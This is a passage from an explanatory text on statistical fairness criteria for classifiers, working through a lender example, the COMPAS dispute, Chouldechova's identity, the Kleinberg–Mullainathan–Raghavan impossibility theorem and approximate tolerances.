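Every score is accurate in both groups. With the threshold at 0.5, the lender approves 55 people in A, of whom 41 repay (about 75%), and 25 people in B, of whom 17 repay (68%). The rates differ because most approved people in A have a score of 0.8, while most in B have 0.6. They couldn't differ if there were only two scores with the threshold between them, because everyone approved would have the same score. By contrast, if a score satisfies independence or separation, every classifier that compares the score with a single threshold satisfies it too.

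### What the records alone can show

Of the three definitions, only independence is useful for checking a table of features and labels. The check replaces the decision with the label and compares repayment rates between groups. In the lender's data, P(Y = 1 | Z = A) is 50% and P(Y = 1 | Z = B) is 32%, so the labels violate independence. Whether that is a fault in the records depends on why the rates differ.

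IBM's toolkit, like AWS's documentation, separates measures of a dataset from measures that also need predictions. But according to Bellamy and colleagues, both categories include a measure called "statistical parity difference". For the lender, this could mean either the 18-point gap in the labels or the 30-point gap in the classifier's decisions, so readers can't tell from the name whether a figure describes the records or the model.

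Separation and sufficiency both hold for any labeled dataset, however biased, if its labels are treated as predictions of themselves. In the records, everyone who repaid and everyone who defaulted would count as correctly predicted, so this test can't show whether the dataset is biased.

If the file also contains past decisions, a certifier can test those. A list of all applicants and the loan officers' decisions is enough to check independence. Separation is harder to check because it requires outcomes for the people the lender refused. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that outcome labels often exist only where someone made a particular decision.

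Suppose the lender had made only the loans its classifier approved. It would know that 16 of the 20 borrowers in B repaid, but not whether the other 80 applicants would have. If none of those 80 would have repaid, the false negative rate in B is 0. If all of them would have, it is 80 out of 96, or 83%. The lender could certify that its past loans satisfied predictive parity and that its approval rates were unequal, but it could not certify anything about separation without assumptions about the people it turned away.

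### Cases the criteria handle badly

Suppose the lender gives every applicant a score of 0.41, the repayment rate in the whole file. Independence holds, because the score has the same distribution in both groups. Separation also holds, because with the threshold at 0.5 nobody gets a loan, so both groups have a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. Only sufficiency fails, because 50% of the people with this score repaid in A and 32% in B. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that constant predictions trivially satisfy their criterion, so they look for the most accurate classifier that meets it.

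Independence can also hold when the lender is careful with one group and careless with the other. Suppose it approves the 50 people in A with a score of 0.8 and picks 50 people in B at random. The approval rates are equal, but 40 of the borrowers in A repay, compared with an average of 16 in B, which leaves about 34 people in B with a default on their record. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on B. Equal approval rates can also mislead when, as Ferrara describes, a model favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the two effects cancel out.

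A perfect classifier, however, fails independence. It would approve the 50 people in A and the 32 in B who repay. Because it makes no errors in either group, it satisfies separation and sufficiency. To satisfy independence too, the lender would have to turn down 18 good payers in A, lend to 18 people in B who will default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in independence, since a predictor that matches the outcome can hardly be discriminatory. Their argument is strong if the labels are trustworthy, but not if clerks have lost some of B's payments.

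Error rates can also change even when the lender or court treats nobody differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging people with minor drug offences, mostly in Black communities. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. Judges needlessly detain the same number of Black defendants as before, but the total number who would not reoffend grows, so the group's false positive rate falls. The lower rate would look like better treatment of Black defendants, although the new policy arguably harms them.

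Calibration has a different weakness, because it lets the lender ignore information it has about individual applicants. Suppose the lender scores group A as before but gives everyone in B a score of 0.32. The scores are calibrated within both groups, because 32% of the people in B do repay. With the threshold at 0.5, the lender rejects everyone in B, including the 20 people the original model identified as good risks, 16 of whom would have repaid.

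Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. In their example, a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants scores people only by zip code, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. If Black applicants also tend to live in zip codes with more defaults, the bank can use its scores to justify refusing nearly all of them. The bank loses money by turning away applicants who would have repaid, but its scores still pass the calibration test. An inexperienced developer who leaves out useful features could produce the same result by accident.

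The same method can also favour a group. If white defendants pose a low risk on average, giving each of them the group's average score would keep all of them out of jail, including the dangerous ones, and the scores would still be calibrated. An auditor can't detect either trick from the scores and outcomes alone, and would need to know what information the developer left out.

### The same definitions in educational testing

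Researchers on educational and employment tests had worked out most of these definitions by 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which raised the question of whether standardized tests discriminated in ways the law prohibited. The paper compares a test score to a model's score, and later success at college or work to the label.

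In the late 1960s T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased against a group if a single prediction line for everyone consistently put that group's later results too high or too low. This definition is close to sufficiency, and equivalent to it if scores and results follow a joint normal distribution. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

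Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. The lender's ratio is 50/50 = 1 in group A and 20/32 ≈ 0.63 in group B, so its classifier would fail Thorndike's criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common name for this ratio in machine learning.

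Other definitions from the period match the modern ones exactly. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out two-sided versions of both, which are separation and sufficiency for yes-or-no decisions.

These researchers also disagreed about what a fairness claim describes. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated fairness as a property of how someone uses the test. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest a practical reason for Cleary's view: a company that designs tests may not know who will take them or how many places a college has to offer. Someone who certifies a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it is in much the same position and can't check any criterion that depends on a threshold.

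In 1981 the US Employment Service began converting each job applicant's test score into a percentile within the applicant's own ethnic group. This practice, called "race-norming," satisfies independence because it gives every group the same distribution of scores. It became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

By then the research on definitions had largely stopped. Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Researchers increasingly concluded that choosing between the criteria was a question of values, which statistics could not settle. In 2001, Cole wrote that the work had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair.

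## Why the group criteria cannot all hold at once

In 1971, Darlington found a conflict between definitions of a fair test. The conflict came up again in 2016, in an argument about a tool that US courts use to assess defendants. Researchers studying that argument proved that separation and sufficiency conflict whenever base rates differ, apart from a few special cases. Independence also conflicts with each of them.

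### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a 2016 news story, tested whether the tool treats Black and white defendants alike. The reporters used records from Broward County, Florida, which mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. They obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants arrested again within two years as reoffenders, although arrests are a flawed record of offences, as discussed earlier.

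The reporters also had to choose a cutoff. They treated medium and high scores together as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because the developer's own guide tells practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in people with those scores. For the Black and white defendants with two years of records, this gave the following counts:

| COMPAS label | Black, not rearrested | Black, rearrested | White, not rearrested | White, rearrested |
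|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
| Medium or high | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 1,488 | 966 |

The positive outcome here is rearrest, so a false positive is someone whom COMPAS labelled higher risk but police did not arrest again. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. ProPublica concluded that the tool tends to overstate Black defendants' risk and understate white defendants' risk. When the reporters counted only the "high" label as a positive prediction, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

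Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, interpreted the same counts differently. Among defendants labeled medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later rearrested, so the label indicated a similar likelihood of rearrest for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores are racially biased.

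The reporters had checked separation, while the company had checked predictive parity, the half of sufficiency that concerns positive predictions. The half that concerns negative predictions fits the counts less well. Among people labeled low risk, police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants, and with about 1,500 people in each group, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. The ten-point scores could still be calibrated, because "low" covers four different scores and the Black defendants with that label may have had more 3s and 4s than the white defendants.

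Chouldechova reanalysed these 6,150 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. The ten-point scores were roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Predictive parity also roughly held at the reporters' cutoff and all higher ones, but the groups' error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs. Longer criminal records among Black defendants explained only part of the difference in error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, a Black defendant's odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times a white defendant's, and still 1.7 times after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

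The base rates also differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova showed that this difference is enough to make the two sides' demands incompatible.

### Errors in ProPublica's data

Hundreds of later papers and arguments rely on ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, but part of it was wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores. The criminal records the reporters collected ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the dataset and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

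| Rate | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the mistake added none. The false negative rates barely changed, because the 998 extra people had almost the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. If anything, the correction is worse for Northpointe, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6. Northpointe had used the same file and also missed the mistake. The base rates still differ, by 13 points instead of 12, so the criteria still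 conflict.

Dropping 998 people does not fix the file's other problems. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out that the two-year window includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, although a pretrial tool is supposed to inform decisions about the period before trial. They also call the choice of cutoff arbitrary and note that records of this kind can show whether someone reoffends only if a court released that person. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% matched a defendant to the wrong records.

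Bao and colleagues conclude that such datasets are a poor benchmark for fairness methods. That seems right for studying how COMPAS treats people in practice, because these faults could shift every figure in the table. But the incompatibility follows from arithmetic that applies to any two-by-two table of predictions and labels, whether or not the data are accurate.

### The identity behind the dispute

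In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have a positive outcome. The classifier predicts a positive outcome for all of them except the share FNR, the false negative rate, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The other (1 − p)N people have a negative outcome. The classifier predicts a positive outcome for the share FPR of them, the false positive rate, so there are (1 − p)N × FPR false positives.

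Positive predictive value, or PPV, links these two numbers. If 80% of the people who get a yes have a positive outcome, there is one false positive for every four true positives, a ratio of 0.25. In general, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p)N × FPR = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

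The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of a positive outcome in the group. The identity reproduces the false positive rates for the lender's classifier and for COMPAS:

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product | False positive rate, counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, A | 50/50 = 1 | 10/40 = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 10/50 = 0.200 |
| Lender, B | 32/68 ≈ 0.471 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 4/68 ≈ 0.059 |
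| COMPAS, Black | 1,901/1,795 ≈ 1.059 | 805/1,369 ≈ 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 | 805/1,795 ≈ 0.448 |
| COMPAS, white | 966/1,488 ≈ 0.649 | 349/505 ≈ 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 | 349/1,488 ≈ 0.235 |

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates must then be proportional to their odds. Suppose the lender finds a better model for group B that matches A's positive predictive value of 80% and false negative rate of 20%. B's false positive rate would be 0.471 × 0.25 × 0.80, or about 9%, compared with 20% for A.

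The lender could instead look for a model that has the same two error rates for B as for A. On average, it would then approve 25.6 of B's 32 good payers and 13.6 of its 68 defaulters. Only 65% of the approved people in B would repay, compared with 80% in A. So the lender can't remove the conflict by making its predictions equally accurate for both groups. In principle, it can match any two of the three rates, but the base rates then determine the third.

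For COMPAS, the odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates, the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants would also have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mostly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The identity shows that Northpointe could not have equalized positive predictive values without some gap in error rates. It doesn't show that the gap had to be this large, or that the company had to aim for equal positive predictive values.

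The group with the higher base rate will usually have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. This helps the lender's group A, because a yes means a loan, but it hurts Black defendants, because a yes means a higher-risk label. Chouldechova considers a policy in which courts give the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants would serve longer on average than white defendants, both among those who reoffend and among those who don't.

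The identity allows an exception when PPV is 100%. The second factor is then zero, so the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates are. Matsui Smola and Smola list this exception and the opposite one, a classifier that gives no positive prediction to anyone with a positive outcome. Suppose the lender could identify half of the good payers in each group with certainty and approved only those people, 25 in A and 16 in B. Both groups would have a positive predictive value of 100%, a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 50%.

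This lender satisfies predictive parity and separation without predicting perfectly. It doesn't satisfy sufficiency, because the share of refused people who would have repaid differs between the groups. That share is 33% in A (25 of 75) and 19% in B (16 of 84).

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity describes yes-or-no answers at a single cutoff. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict would remain even if judges and loan officers saw the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no answers.

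"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves a theorem about three conditions from the previous section: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. If a score meets all three, then either the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof starts with calibration. The 20 people in group B with a score of 0.8 have scores that add up to 20 × 0.8 = 16, and calibration means that 16 of them repaid. In each group, the sum of the scores equals the number of people who repaid at every score, so the group's total score equals the total number of its members who repaid. For the lender, A's total is 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, and B's is 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32.

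The balance conditions say how the total has to be divided. Let x be the average score of people who defaulted and y the average score of people who repaid. Balance requires x to be the same in both groups, and likewise y. In group A, 50 people defaulted and 50 repaid, so their scores add up to 50x + 50y. In group B, 68 defaulted and 32 repaid, so theirs add up to 68x + 32y. Setting these sums equal to the totals that calibration requires gives one equation for each group:

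50x + 50y = 50

68x + 32y = 32

Each equation describes a straight line, and a score that meets all three conditions has to lie on both lines. The equation for A simplifies to y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the equation for B gives 68x + 32 − 32x = 32, or 36x = 0. So x = 0 and y = 1.

Scores can't be below 0, so if the defaulters' average is 0, every one of them has a score of 0. Scores also can't be above 1, so if the average for people who repaid is 1, every one of them has a score of 1. A score that satisfies all three conditions for these two groups must therefore predict perfectly.

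The same reasoning works for any base rates strictly between 0 and 1. Dividing a group's equation by the number of people in it gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

This line passes through x = 0, y = 1, which is perfect prediction, whatever p is. Its slope is −(1 − p)/p, so groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes. Such lines can cross only once, so they meet only at perfect prediction.

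Calibration keeps each group on its own line. The lender's actual scores average x = 0.32 and y = 0.68 in A, and x ≈ 0.24 and y = 0.50 in B, and each pair satisfies its own group's equation. The lender could move either group along its line by making its predictions for that group more or less informative, but it can bring the two groups to the same point only if its predictions are perfect for both.

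The proof uses very little of what calibration requires. It needs only each group's total to be right, so the theorem also applies to a score that is badly off for particular people but correct on average in each group. Matsui Smola and Smola show that even this is more than necessary. Suppose the score overestimates the repayment rate by the same amount c in both groups, so that

(1 − p)x + py = p + c

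Subtracting B's equation from A's cancels c and leaves (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)(y − x) = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>. If the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1, which again is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1. A lender therefore can't avoid the conflict by making its scores equally wrong for both groups.

The theorem also explains why separation and sufficiency conflict. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration, but if scores satisfy it, the lender can make them calibrated within both groups, as before, by replacing each score with the repayment rate of the people who received it. If the original scores also satisfied separation, the new ones do too. Separation implies both kinds of balance, so by the theorem the new scores must all be 0 or 1. The original scores must then have separated the people who would repay from those who would default without error.

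### The two exceptions

If the groups have equal base rates, their lines coincide, and any point on the line meets all three conditions. The lender could give everyone a score equal to the shared base rate, but that would not help it choose whom to lend to. More informative scores can also meet the conditions. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom repaid, and the model gives 0.8 to 50 people and 0.2 to the other 50. If 40 of the people scored 0.8 and 10 of those scored 0.2 repaid in each group, then calibration and both balance conditions hold.

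Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria at once but don't guarantee it. If the model gave everyone in B a score of 0.5, the scores would still be calibrated, but good payers' scores would average 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. A certifier who finds equal base rates in a dataset therefore can't infer that a model trained on it will treat the groups alike.

The other exception is perfect prediction, which requires that people with identical features always have the same outcome. Tools that forecast human behaviour fall far short of this. According to ProPublica, COMPAS ranks the risk of two randomly chosen defendants in the right order about 64% of the time using its three labels and about 66% using its ten-point scores, compared with 50% for a coin toss. More rows of the same data wouldn't make prediction perfect, because the lender would still have applicants with the same recorded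 features but different outcomes.

### Independence and the other two criteria

Northpointe and its critics were not arguing for independence, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to justify for predicting crime. But employers and universities often want equal selection rates, so it matters whether independence can hold alongside one of the other criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola set out what remains possible for each pair when base rates differ:

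| Pair of criteria | Predictions that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect ones |
| Independence and separation | Only those that carry no information about the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

Their own proofs use advanced mathematics to cover all scores at once, but elementary arguments are enough to see why each result holds.

Under sufficiency, people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of these repayment rates, weighted by the share of the group that has each score. Independence makes those shares the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. In the lender's case, the scores satisfy sufficiency, but A has 50 people with a score of 0.8 and B has only 20. If B also had 50, and 80% of them repaid along with 20% of the others, its base rate would be 50% instead of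 32%.

This conflict has no exceptions, so independence, separation and sufficiency can all hold only if base rates are equal. When base rates differ, even the perfect classifier described earlier fails independence.

For independence and separation, the approval rate in a group is the sum of two parts, the good payers who get loans and the defaulters who get loans:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

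Here TPR is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR. Separation makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. The difference between the groups' approval rates is then (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)(TPR − FPR), and independence requires this to be zero. If the base rates p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> differ, TPR must equal FPR, so the lender approves good payers and defaulters at the same rate, and its decisions are no better than chance at telling them apart.

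Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through this conflict with an invented bank that has 6,000 mortgage applicants with long experience of work and 2,000 younger ones. A third of the experienced applicants repay on time, but only a tenth of the younger ones do. The researchers compare three ways of selecting applications for a closer look:

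| Selection rule | Selected, experienced / young | Good payers selected, experienced / young | Others selected, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Rule A satisfies both criteria but performs no better than a lottery. Rule B is much better at finding good payers and satisfies separation, but it selects a larger share of the experienced applicants. Rule C restores equal selection rates, but only by being laxer with young applicants who won't repay on time. To beat the lottery, the bank has to accept an inequality in at least one of the three columns.

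Applying the argument at every possible cutoff extends it from classifiers to scores. At each cutoff, the share of repayers who score above it must equal the share of defaulters who do. The score then has the same distribution among repayers and defaulters, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* slightly overstates a related conflict. It states that when base rates differ, the groups' overall average scores can't be equal if both kinds of balance hold. But giving everyone a score of 0.41 satisfies both kinds of balance and gives every group the same overall average. The claim is correct for any score that is higher on average for people who repay than for people who default.

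Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on a test of independence. This advice is sensible but sometimes hard to follow. They note that organisations often use independence because they lack reliable outcome labels, which are needed to calculate the base rates.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume that each person has one of two outcomes, that both outcomes occur in each group, and that the equalities hold exactly. The criteria can hold approximately in more cases, but those cases are also limited, as the next section explains. Two groups with different base rates are enough to produce the conflict, so adding more groups doesn't avoid it.

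The impossibility proofs assume almost nothing about how the predictions are made. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* allows any method of assigning scores, including those that use group membership or involve chance. A developer therefore can't resolve the conflict between the criteria by deleting race from the features, adding it, or switching to a better algorithm that still makes mistakes.

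The results also apply to human judgement. If Broward County's judges stopped using COMPAS and decided on their own whom to treat as dangerous, their decisions would still have false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, linked by Chouldechova's identity. If the groups' base rates differed and the judges made both kinds of mistake, these measures couldn't all be equal across groups. The inequality would be harder to see, because judges rarely write down a probability and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. So an unequal error rate isn't in itself a reason to prefer a judge to a tool, since the judge's decisions might be as unequal or worse.

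The theorems apply to whatever outcomes were recorded, so errors in the labels can create a conflict that doesn't exist in reality. In the lost-payments example described earlier, 50 people in each group really repaid, but clerks entered 18 of B's repayments as defaults. Suppose the lender approves 50 people in each group, of whom 40 really repay. This classifier satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency when judged by the true outcomes. But if the clerks lost payments at random, only about 26 of B's 50 approved borrowers would be recorded as repaying. An auditor using these records would calculate a positive predictive value of 51% in B and 80% in A, and a false positive rate of 36% in B and 20% in A, and would conclude that the classifier is unfair.

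Incomplete records can also hide a conflict between the criteria. In the smaller file of approved applicants only, both groups have a base rate of 80%, so a model could meet every criterion on that file. The same model would have to violate at least one criterion among all applicants.

A certifier can use the base rates in a table of features and labels to rule out some combinations of criteria before anyone trains a model. For the lender's file, the certifier could state that no model tested against these labels will satisfy both independence and sufficiency, and that none will satisfy both separation and sufficiency unless it makes no mistakes. The certifier could not promise that every model trained on the file will be free of bias in all three senses, because no model can be with these labels.

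Which criterion to give up can't be settled mathematically, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explicitly decline to recommend one. The choice depends on what fairness requires, a question taken up after the next section. The identity can, however, be used to calculate the effects of each option. Chouldechova considers keeping the positive predictive value for Black defendants at the 59% found for white defendants, while also lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate. The false negative rate for Black defendants would then have to rise from 28% to about 70%, so COMPAS would fail to flag most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to equalize the error rates and let positive predictive values differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. A higher-risk label would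 then no longer mean the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, which is the inequality Northpointe treated as the one to avoid when it defended COMPAS.

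## How far the criteria can be met approximately

The proofs so far concern exact equality, but a certificate would state a tolerance. A lender might accept error rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The importance of the conflict between the criteria then depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how well the model predicts.

### What the approximate theorem rules out

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* also contains a theorem for scores that meet its three conditions, calibration within groups and balance for each of the two classes, only to within a relative tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, good payers' average score in one group has to be within 5% of the average in the other. For such scores, either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or good payers average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as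 ε does. Scores can therefore come close to meeting all three conditions only near one of the two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect prediction.

The statement of the theorem leaves f unspecified, so a lender can't tell from it whether 5% is a small tolerance or a large one. The proof uses

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

which is about 0.32 at ε = 0.05. The lender's base rates differ by only 0.18, so at that tolerance the theorem rules out nothing. It starts to restrict the lender when ε falls below 0.0225. At ε = 0.01, good payers would have to average at least 0.895, compared with 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B now.

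This is a weakness of the bound, and the conflict remains at larger tolerances. For calibrated scores, the lender can calculate the size of the conflict directly. Suppose it keeps A's scores, where good payers average 0.68 and defaulters 0.32, and looks for a better model for B. Calibration keeps B's averages on the line 68x + 32y = 32 from the previous section. The best compromise on that line is an average of about 0.56 for good payers and 0.20 for defaulters, each 11.5 points below A's. Moving along the line to shrink one gap widens the other. The lender could therefore meet a tolerance of 12 points, at least on paper, but not 10 points unless A's predictions improved too.

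### The size of the conflict for yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova's identity gives the same kind of answer for classifiers. If positive predictive value is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups, the base rates determine the false positive rates:

| Base rates | False positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 32% | 20% and 9.4% | 10.6 points |
| 50% and 45% | 20% and 16.4% | 3.6 points |

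With a tolerance of 5 points, the first pair of groups fails and the second passes.

The lender could also spread the inequality over all three rates. If B's positive predictive value and false negative rate are each 6 points lower than A's, at 74% and 14%, the identity gives B a false positive rate of 14.2%, which is within 6 points of A's 20%. So even with base rates 18 points apart, it is arithmetically possible for the groups to be within 6 points of each other on every rate. But the lender would need a classifier for B that approves 86% of good payers and only 14% of defaulters. Its classifier for A approves 80% of good payers and 20% of defaulters, and its current classifier for B approves only half of the good payers.

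Independence is harder to approximate. If separation holds, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the invented bank that Bargh and colleagues described in January 2026, the base rates are 33% and 10%. If the bank approved 70% of good payers and 30% of others in both groups, approval rates would differ by about 9 points. To reduce that gap to 5 points, the bank would have to cut the 40-point difference between those two rates to about 21 points, making it much worse at telling good payers from others.

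If sufficiency holds, more accurate predictions narrow the gap in approval rates, but only up to a point. The gap equals the difference in base rates divided by the difference between the repayment rates of approved and refused people. For the lender this is 0.18/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30, which matches its existing 30-point gap. The divisor can't exceed 1, so any classifier that satisfies sufficiency must approve the two groups at rates at least 18 points apart. Allowing the groups' repayment rates to differ by 5 points among people given the same decision lowers this minimum only to about 14.

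### Tolerances on real datasets

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem is much less of an obstacle in practice than people think, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They suggest a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. On a grid of whole percentages, they counted the combinations of error rates and positive predictive values that fit the identity for two groups. Across all the base rates they tried, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained when the two groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

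They found the most combinations when both base rates were near 50%. This is because the identity depends on odds, and the same gap between base rates makes less difference to the odds ratio near 50%. Base rates of 50% and 40% give odds that differ by a factor of 1.5, while for 20% and 10% the factor is 2.25.

The researchers then tested whether actual selections of people could achieve such rates, using five real datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese student grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaires and a US census survey. For each outcome and protected attribute, they used an optimiser to search for a set of k people, such as loan recipients, for which both error rates and the positive predictive value were similar across groups. To imitate an imperfect model, they required that 30% of the k people be chosen wrongly. They counted rates as similar if their ratio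 was between 0.8 and 1.2. They used ratios here rather than differences because rates of 0.2% and 4% differ by less than 5 percentage points, although one is 20 times the other.

Bell and colleagues found such a set for at least one k in 29 of 32 cases. In 15 of those cases, they found one for every k. The three cases where they found none for any k were the Ukrainian language exam grouped by sex, the German exam grouped by urban or rural home, and the Taiwanese loans grouped by education.

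The total of 29 makes the problem look easier than it is for the lender, because in 15 of the 32 cases the base rates differed by less than 5 points. Only four cases had a gap as large as the lender's 18 points. One of these had no solution, and the other three had solutions only for k up to 10%, 50% and 55% of the people. Dividing people into smaller groups also tends to widen the gaps. For income in the US survey, solutions existed for k up to 50% when the groups were races, but only up to 35% when they were combinations of race and sex.

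The optimiser also knew everyone's outcome when it chose the sets. A real lender has to choose from features alone, before anyone repays or defaults. The experiment therefore shows that it is mathematically possible to meet the criteria approximately, and Bell and colleagues describe finding a model that does so as the next step.

### Scarce places and the choice of tolerance

Solutions were easier to find when k was small, as it often is for public programmes with few places. Bell and colleagues explain that a calibrated model has a higher positive predictive value when it selects only the highest-scoring people, which allows a wider range of values for the other rates.

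Another, less reassuring reason is that nearly everyone with a positive outcome misses out when places are scarce. Both groups then have false negative rates close to 100%, so the ratio between them is close to 1. False negative rates of 80% and 95% pass the researchers' test, even though people with a positive outcome are four times as likely to be selected in the first group (20%) as in the second (5%).

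Something like this must have happened with the diabetes data, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the positive outcome, a risk of early diabetes. Solutions existed only for k up to 10%. Chouldechova's identity implies that in any such set, men at risk were at least about three times as likely to be selected as women at risk.

Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance and consulting stakeholders. But they chose their own tolerances based on what they considered reasonable, without asking borrowers, students or patients. For a bank with 10,000 good payers in each group, a gap of 5 percentage points in false negative rates means refusing 500 more good payers in one group than in the other. Among the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data whom police did not rearrest, 10 percentage points is about 180 people with a higher-risk label.

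A tolerance can limit either the difference between two groups' rates or their ratio, and this choice matters as well as the tolerance's size. A 10-point tolerance accepts false positive rates of 14% and 5%, a nearly threefold difference. A ratio test can be just as lax when rates are high, and its result can depend on whether the developer applies it to the false negative rate or the true positive rate, even though each is 1 minus the other. A certifier who promised error rates "within 20%" would have to name the rate and say whether the 20% referred to a difference or a ratio.

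### Calibration with one equal error rate

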